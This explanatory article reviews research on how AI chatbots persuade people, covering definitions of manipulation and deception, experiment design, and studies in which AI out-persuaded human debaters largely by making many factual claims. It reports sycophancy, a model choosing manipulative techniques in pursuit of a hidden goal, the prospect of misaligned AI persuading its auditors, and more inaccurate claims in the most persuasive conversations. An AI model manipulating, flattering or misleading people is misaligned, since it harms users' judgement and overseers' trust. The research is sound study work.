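# How AI systems persuade people and win their trust

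## What is persuasion by an AI system, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion is an attempt by an AI system to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. People welcome some of this influence; for example, they sign up for coaching or weight-loss programmes because they want a push. Researchers worry more about its use in scams, propaganda or bad advice. They take their definitions mainly from philosophy and their methods from the survey experiments of psychology and political science.

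### Kinds of influence

Writers on medical ethics usually divide influence into three kinds. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes them as rational persuasion, which works by reason and argument; coercion, which works by threats that a person cannot resist; and manipulation, which is everything in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether every influence between the other two should be called manipulation.

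*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapted these ideas to chatbots. It uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) kept these definitions for its experiments and distinguished them from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves.

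To illustrate the differences, suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a savings account that pays 5% a year. She loses the interest if she withdraws any money within three years. The chatbot could handle the conversation in four ways.

- It states the rate and the penalty, compares the account with one that pays 3% and allows withdrawals, asks whether she expects any large bills, and recommends the three-year account. This is rational persuasion. She can check each step and say no.
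- It asks what her children will think of her if she reaches old age with nothing, and returns to the point whenever she hesitates. It has told her nothing false, but it is working on her guilt and not on her judgement of the account. This is manipulation.
- It tells her that the offer closes at midnight, when the bank has set no deadline. This is deception.
- It shows her a sign-up form with the three-year account already ticked and the other account one click away. This is a nudge.

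A threat to freeze her current account unless she signed would be coercion. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues considered coercion by AI systems largely hypothetical and focused on persuasion.

These categories are harder to separate than the example suggests. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as separate from manipulation, yet the 2024 list of persuasive mechanisms includes default options, anchoring (showing one number first to influence how people judge later ones) and cherry-picking. A chatbot that gave the customer five true reasons for the three-year account but did not mention the penalty would be hard to classify. So would one that disclosed the penalty in jargon she could not follow, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as disguised manipulation. They also concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because one conversation often mixes both kinds. A fitness coach,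 for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The labels therefore fit single messages better than whole conversations, so Akbulut and colleagues check each of the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

Another difficulty is that many philosophical accounts require a manipulator to act intentionally and covertly, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. The 2024 definitions of manipulative chatbot outputs drop both conditions and are based only on a message's likely effect on its reader, so they apply whether or not the model has intentions.

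Two kinds of harm follow from the scheme. Process harm is interference with a person's ability to decide for herself, which manipulation causes whatever happens next. Outcome harm is a bad result. The customer whom the chatbot frightened with a false deadline may do very well out of the account, in which case she has suffered only process harm. The customer who got honest advice may lose her job after a year and forfeit the interest, a bad outcome even though the process was blameless. Legal rules tend to depend on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

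Researchers need a separate measurement for each of the two harms. Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model. Neither measurement can replace the other, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

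### Trust and reliance

Persuasion is easier when the person already trusts the system. Research on automation distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, though in ordinary speech "trust" covers both. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to chatbots, adopts this standard distinction from Lee and See. Here, trust means a person's willingness to believe or depend on an AI system without checking it, and reliance means acting on its advice or turning to it with problems.

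People's trust in an AI system can differ from their reliance on it, because reliance also depends on the task, their confidence in their own judgement and what else is available. A bank customer may distrust the bank's chatbot but follow its advice anyway because the local branch has closed. Another customer may trust it completely and never open an account. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance by what people do rather than what they feel, and notes that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear.

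The goal is appropriate reliance, rather than more or less trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A person relies appropriately if she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly. Someone who follows every recommendation of a very accurate system will do well, but she is only complying. Chat logs rarely show whether a user is relying appropriately or only complying. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but not most of their private beliefs and later decisions.

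A chatbot may earn trust by presenting itself as a friend, not only by being accurate. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT saw an early case with the program he described in *ELIZA* (1966), which picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned them into a therapist's questions. According to his account, which Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce, his secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

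### Where the aim comes from

A chatbot's influence can serve at least three different sources of purpose, and they raise different worries.

Often a person decides what the model argues for, as when a campaign, a company or a fraudster writes its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Most of the experimental evidence concerns persuasion toward an assigned position, because researchers have to assign one before they can measure whether the model persuades anyone.

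A product can also influence people when nobody has set out to change their views on a particular subject. A company that wants users to keep coming back has reason to favour a chatbot that flatters them. Developers also commonly adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that this can promote sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic companion app might tell the bank's customer that her plan is excellent, whatever the plan is. There is less direct evidence about products that hold attention, but researchers have begun to test models for manipulative design patterns. DarkBench, a set of test prompts from 2025, covers patterns that include sycophancy and tactics for retaining users.

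The remaining possibility is that the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the prospect that AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning objectives that differ from those their makers intended, could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Experiments on manipulation can be mistaken for evidence of this. In one condition of the work by Akbulut and colleagues, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal but did not tell it to use manipulative techniques. The model selected any manipulative techniques itself, but it used them to pursue a goal the researchers had set.

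### How an experiment measures influence

In the basic design, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and ask again. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the answers to three such questions about a British policy to get each score.

A before-and-after comparison alone would mislead, because people's answers drift for all sorts of reasons, including second thoughts after seeing the question once. So researchers also need a control group, and they let chance decide who goes into it. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, and a later difference between them then points to the conversation. The persuasive effect is that difference:

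persuasive effect = average final score with persuasion − average final score without it

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this measure across three experiments with 76,977 participants. In practice, researchers refine it. The 2026 analysis, for example, also adjusts for each person's starting score, the issue and how many conversations they had already had. Somebody who starts at 85 will probably finish near 85 whatever the chatbot does, so adjusting for the starting score removes much of the noise.

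The measured effect of an AI's persuasion depends heavily on what the control group did. In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which cancels out any effect of simply having a pleasant exchange with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards slanted towards one side, so their results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A small effect in their design could be consistent with a large one in the 2026 design.

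Suppose a consumer group tests a bank's chatbot on 800 people, using the statement "A three-year account is a good place for most people's savings." The group randomly assigns 400 people to talk with the chatbot and 400 to have a conversation about gardening.

| Invented experiment | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the bank's chatbot | 47 | 58 |
| Talked about gardening | 47 | 48 |

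The chatbot group rose by 11 points, but the gardening group rose by 1 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 58 − 48 = 10 points.

Another 800 people would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points (a measure of how widely they spread), the standard error of the difference is √(25²/400 + 25²/400), or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10-point estimate, from about 6.5 to 13.5. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With only 40 people in each group, the estimate could still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to 21, so researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

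Researchers can still mislead themselves by measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that showed an effect. To guard against this, they can preregister a study, which means publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that readers can see what they changed. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their 2026 experiments and state that a later follow-up survey was not preregistered. Results can also be biased if people drop out of some groups more than others, because this can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Drop-out was uneven in two of the four experiments, so the team had to check that its main comparisons held under pessimistic assumptions about the people who had left.

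An effect of 10 points is an average change in people's scores, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot changed the minds of 10% of people. Suppose there are 100 people, anyone scoring above 50 counts as a supporter, and nobody's score would have moved without the chatbot.

| What happens to the 100 people | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Half go from 30 to 40, half from 70 to 80 | 10 points | 0 |
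| Ten go from 0 to 100, ninety do not move | 10 points | 10 |
| All go from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |

The average change is the same in each case, but the number of people who cross the midpoint depends on where they started and on whether the change is spread across many people or concentrated in a few.

The same gap appears in the first two of the 2026 experiments, where AI systems shifted attitudes by about 14 points on average, yet 48% of the people who began as opponents and talked to an AI ended up as supporters. Persuasion doesn't account for all of that 48%, because a few people near the midpoint will cross it whenever they are asked twice. Averages also hide which people moved more. In the 2025 experiments, the typical effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

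Some researchers count how many people change sides. Akbulut and colleagues record a "belief flip" when a person who began on the opposite side of 50 moves to the side the model argued for, and a "strengthening" when a person who was neutral or already on that side moves further in that direction. They report both as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 30 of 100 opponents flip after talking to a chatbot and 20 of 100 flip after reading cards, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and the ratio between them is about 1.7, although only 1.5 times as many people flipped. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 on immigration attitudes, using a binary outcome where each person counts as either for or against. If the two answers are scored 0 and 1, that is about 20 extra people in every hundred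 on the chatbot's side, which cannot be compared directly with a shift of 20 points on a 100-point scale.

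## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI systems changed people's attitudes more than any group of human persuaders did, including elite debaters. The experiments used one-to-one text conversations about British policy. Earlier research had mostly found that people and AI systems were about equally persuasive. Models have improved since then, but researchers have also moved from testing single written messages, as many early studies did, to testing live conversations.

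### Earlier comparisons

Campaigns already pay experts to write political messages, so political messaging was a natural early test of AI persuasion. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, write messages in the voice of an American political party. They tested these against messages by human persuasion experts on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues.

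*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended in May 2025. The average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 25, as in the bank example, that is half a point.

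That average covers very different results. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven used a single message that the reader could not reply to. When the researchers analysed model, format and topic together, AI performed better, relative to people, in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this pattern could be due to chance, because twelve results are too few for an analysis with that many factors.

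Two of the pooled studies show how much the results depend on the set-up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

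GPT-4 did best when it had the personal data. The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side were then 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%, which Salvi and colleagues describe as how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, leaving out ties. Without the personal data, the odds were 21.9% higher (95% confidence interval −16.2% to 77.3%), so GPT-4 may have been no more persuasive than a human.

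The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07 rather than 0.04, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than people, but this experiment cannot establish whether the data made it more persuasive.

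Participants in these debates also had to argue a side, which complicates the result. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side the researchers had assigned them. GPT-4's advantage therefore came partly from not strengthening the other person's view.

Many such comparisons are also weak because the human persuaders have little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid them for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They knew the partner might be a person or an AI. They chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024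 model from Anthropic, and 59.9% of the time with a human.

Some of that agreement isn't persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy is a better measure of what the persuaders added.

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |
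| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |

However, Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one point with each question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly four by the tenth question. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although DeepSeek was better at talking people into wrong answers.

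### AI against debaters and canvassers

The quiz and the GPT-4 debates matched AI systems with ordinary members of an online panel. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether people with more talent, training and motivation could do better. They recruited persuadees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked how far they agreed with one of ten policy stances:

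- return historic objects taken from other countries
- abolish the two-child benefit cap
- allow more immigrants
- keep the monarchy
- legalise physician-assisted suicide
- ban social media for under-16s
- back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory
- impose tougher penalties on peaceful protesters who block roads, rail or energy sites
- protect controversial speech at universities
- raise the state pension age.

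Each stance came with a cost. The one on immigration, for example, mentioned a strain on public services, so agreeing meant accepting a trade-off.

Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the neutral control chat with ChatGPT-4o. The pair exchanged written messages for up to ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments on political persuasion.

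Four groups of people competed with them, the first three in Study 1 and the canvassers in Study 3.

- The 132 random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to be representative of the UK. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and did not prepare.
- The 87 tournament winners had come through a contest in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. They earned £24 an hour and had four days' notice.
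- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They earned £30 an hour and had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations. They also voted on which stances they could argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones.
- The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance.

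The top four people in every group except the random laypeople won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also did not ask them which they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Many may still have guessed. In Study 1, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to produce, whereas the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In Salvi and colleagues' study, participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about three-quarters of the time, even though it was instructed to write only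 a sentence or two at each stage.

The AI systems were more persuasive than all four groups. The table shows each group's persuasive effect compared with the control chat, in points on the 100-point scale, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
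| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Adding the two figures in any row gives an AI effect of about 13 points. The debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of that and the random laypeople a little over a third. Skill clearly helped the human persuaders, but not by much. Despite years of international competition, the debaters did only about one point better than the tournament winners, and the intervals for the two groups overlap. The medium may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they normally talk to people in person. In a later experiment with real donations, canvassers from the same firm also raised less money than an AI.

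The AI's lead was larger among people whose starting attitudes were less favourable, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. Part of this difference comes from the limit of the scale, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, whoever is talking to them. The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

### Could the best people match it?

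To check whether the group average hid a few people as persuasive as the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 of the debaters took part twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

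These individual estimates are less certain than the group averages because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each and the debaters about 18 in Study 1. A few unusually stubborn partners could greatly lower anyone's raw average. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a method that moves each person's estimate towards their group's average. It is usually more accurate than using raw averages, but it also makes exceptional scores less likely. When they repeated the analysis without it, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates. People who can match the AI must be rare in these groups, though a few hundred estimates based on so few conversations each cannot prove that there are none.

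In Study 1, the AI did have one advantage over the debaters because its instructions told it which strategy to use. In Study 2, the researchers shared those instructions with 43 returning debaters as part of a coaching tool. The debaters could also practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see how far the other person's views had moved in each, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They used the tool for two four-hour sessions and then argued the same issues again.

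After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have become more persuasive. Because no group of debaters returned without coaching, any improvement could have come from practice.

After coaching, the debaters moved persuadees by 9.7 points compared with the control chat, the best human result in the experiments. The AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). Its lead before coaching was 6.0 points in the same analysis, which estimates the AI's effect separately in each study, rather than the 4.6 in the table. Eight hours of coaching is little compared with the debaters' average of nine years' experience, and nobody has tested whether months of such training would do more.

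### Why a debate can end in a draw

In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, had a 51.2% win rate across 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. With only 100 debates, chance could move that rate by about ten points in either direction. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and ran for six turns. Five raters assessed each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model ranked sixth out of 21 on average score.

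The raters found the model clearer, more confident and more formal than its opponents, but no more convincing or original, and no better on evidence. It was older than most of the models that beat the elite debaters in 2025 and 2026, which may explain some of the difference in results. But the same model could tie in one test and win in the other, because the tests measure different things.

Asking people who argued better doesn't measure how much their own views changed. Suppose a bank's chatbot argues for a three-year account and a branch adviser argues against it in front of two customers. Both customers think the chatbot argued better, so it wins by two votes to none. But on an attitude scale, one customer's support for the account rises from 20 to 25 out of 100, and the other's stays at 90. The average change is 2.5 points, and the first customer still opposes the account.

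It also matters whether the persuader faces an opponent. In a debate, an experienced speaker can answer a misleading figure immediately. In the 2026 experiments, only the person being persuaded could object, and few people have a reply ready on a topic like the state pension age. A persuader in a private conversation can also respond to that person's doubts, while the raters of a debate only watch.

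The two measures are still related. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they had named as the winner, human or AI. Raters may have given the win to the side that had already moved them, so this doesn't show that winning a debate changes minds. The debate result is probably the better guide to a televised debate or a public hearing, where the other side can reply. The attitude results apply more directly to someone alone with a chatbot.

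### Limits of the comparison

All the 2026 conversations took place in text, which may suit a language model better than a canvasser. No one appears to have published a contest of this kind by voice or face to face, where people could also draw on tone, expression and personal standing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the medium may matter less than expected. One found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, and the other found that high-quality, nonjudgmental listening made video conversations no more persuasive. Neither compared a person with an AI, so they are weak evidence about how a canvasser would do against an AI in person.

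The people being persuaded also did not know their persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For example, a customer might give more weight to her sister's opinion of the three-year account than to 14 minutes of messages from a debating champion.

Some of the rules slowed the human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and they did not let people type while waiting for a reply. A professional campaigner would probably have prepared answers ready to send. Speed seems to matter a great deal, because the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

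The AI was also trying to persuade, following instructions that researchers had chosen for their effectiveness. The results therefore show how much a campaign or company could change people's views by using these models to persuade, but not how much an ordinary chatbot sways someone who asks it to explain the benefit cap.

The participants were also a fairly narrow group. In the 2026 experiments, the people being persuaded were English-speaking adults from one paid panel, discussing British policy. Participants in the GPT-4 debates and the quiz came through the same website, and Hölbling and colleagues found that all seven studies in their review relied on online panels, mostly in the United States. AI systems have therefore been persuasive in more than one country, but mainly with people who sign up for paid research.

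Payment also keeps people's attention. The people being persuaded earned about £12 an hour, and half of them stayed for 14 minutes or more. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Unpaid users may leave before an AI system has had time to persuade them.

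## What makes an AI system persuasive?

Much of the persuasive power that researchers have measured in AI systems seems to come from the number of factual claims the systems make. A chatbot can make dozens in a conversation where a human debater makes a handful. The evidence for this explanation is strong but incomplete. The same experiments also suggest that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones.

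### The 19-model study

Much of the evidence comes from three experiments from 2025, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. The models held more than 91,000 conversations with British adults, lasting nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned which model each person talked to, which strategy it followed and whether it had personal data about them. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately.

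| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, best method | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
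| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

The conversations were 41% more persuasive than the written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. This may be partly because a nine-minute conversation can hold far more material than a 200-word message.

Models trained with more computing power were generally more persuasive. The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had all prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models for which AI companies did the final training, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The newer version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although those two probably took much more computing power to train.

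Hackenburg and colleagues attribute such differences to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. AI companies reveal little about how they do this, so the team tried two methods of its own. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this did not reliably make the models more persuasive. In the other, they trained a separate "reward model" to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift the listener's view the most.

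This second method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's models or safeguards.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. In the most basic, they asked the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, show that other people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing, which canvassers call deep canvassing. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. This ranking applies to opinions, but information-heavy conversations appear to be less effective at getting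 people to take political action.

### Counting claims

To find out why some conditions worked better, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation. For example, "this account pays 5%" counts as a fact-checkable claim, but "this account is a sensible choice" does not. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

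Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across all the conditions, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the models that companies had finished training themselves.

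The reward model fits this account less well. It increased the open models' effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about a third of a point. Extra claims may add more when a model makes few of them, but the reward model may also have picked replies that were better for reasons other than their number of claims.

### Slowing the AI down

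Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their 2026 experiments by limiting some of the AI persuaders to the speed and message length of the elite debaters. The models' messages kept missing the assigned length, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily until its average length came close to the debaters'.

| | AI at full speed | AI at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
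| Delay before a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Lead over coached debaters | 4.1 points | 0.0 points |

The interval for the slowed AI's lead runs from −1.7 to 1.6 points, so any remaining difference is probably small. Shorter conversations can't explain the loss of the lead, because people exchanged about as many messages with the slowed AI as with the fast one.

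People's ratings of their partners also suggest that information helps make an AI persuasive. When the AI slowed down, ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on 100-point scales. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by between 6 and 7 points. People also found the slowed AI more human-like, but this evidently did not make up for the lost information.

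However, slowing the AI changed several things at once. People read fewer words and claims, and they had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate and argue against what they read. If so, speed would matter apart from how much the AI says.

The debaters' results also suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, but this was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they went from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was only as persuasive as they were. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept some of its lead. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used each one more effectively.

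### Does the number of claims cause the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues plotted average persuasive effect against average claims per conversation for 13 conditions with human or AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the 13 averages (R² = 0.89). They put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI conditions alone. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

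This correlation doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people. Suppose a bank finds that the branches whose advisers quote the most figures also sell the most accounts. The figures may help sell the accounts, but those branches may also have the most experienced advisers, who would sell more even without quoting figures. Similarly, the elite debaters differed from the random laypeople in skill, preparation and pay as well as in how many claims they made, and the AI differed from both in speed and length.

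With only 13 points, anything else that happened to rise in roughly the same order would also fit well. Each point averages many conversations, which smooths out the differences between individuals, so the line could fit the averages almost perfectly and still poorly predict how far any one person's opinion will move.

Other evidence makes it more likely that factual claims help cause the persuasion. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that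 these chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence. This shows that factual content matters, but not that 30 claims persuade better than 10.

If making more claims does persuade people better, there are at least three possible reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell them apart. The example of the bank's customer shows how they differ.

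- Each claim may add a little weight. The interest rate moves her slightly, the comparison with other banks moves her a little more, and so on.
- More claims may raise the chance of reaching the argument that matters to her. She ignores eleven points about interest but changes her mind at the twelfth, because it concerns her plan to retire in three years.
- The quantity itself may act as a cue. She cannot judge the twelve points, but she assumes that an account with so much in its favour must be good.

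These explanations have different consequences. If people need to hear one particular argument, a persuader who knew which argument that was would need far fewer claims. If quantity is only a cue, irrelevant facts would work nearly as well as relevant ones. The chatbot would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues class as manipulation, even though its messages would look like rational persuasion. Researchers could test for this shortcut by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying their relevance.

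### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check the claims made in the 19-model study. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained 22 claims on average, of which six or seven (about 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in a typical conversation in the study.

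The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

People in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was just 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

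People who cannot check a chatbot's claims may judge the chatbot instead. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested how well ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, could correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A chatbot can therefore present plenty of facts and still fail to persuade people because they doubt its motives.

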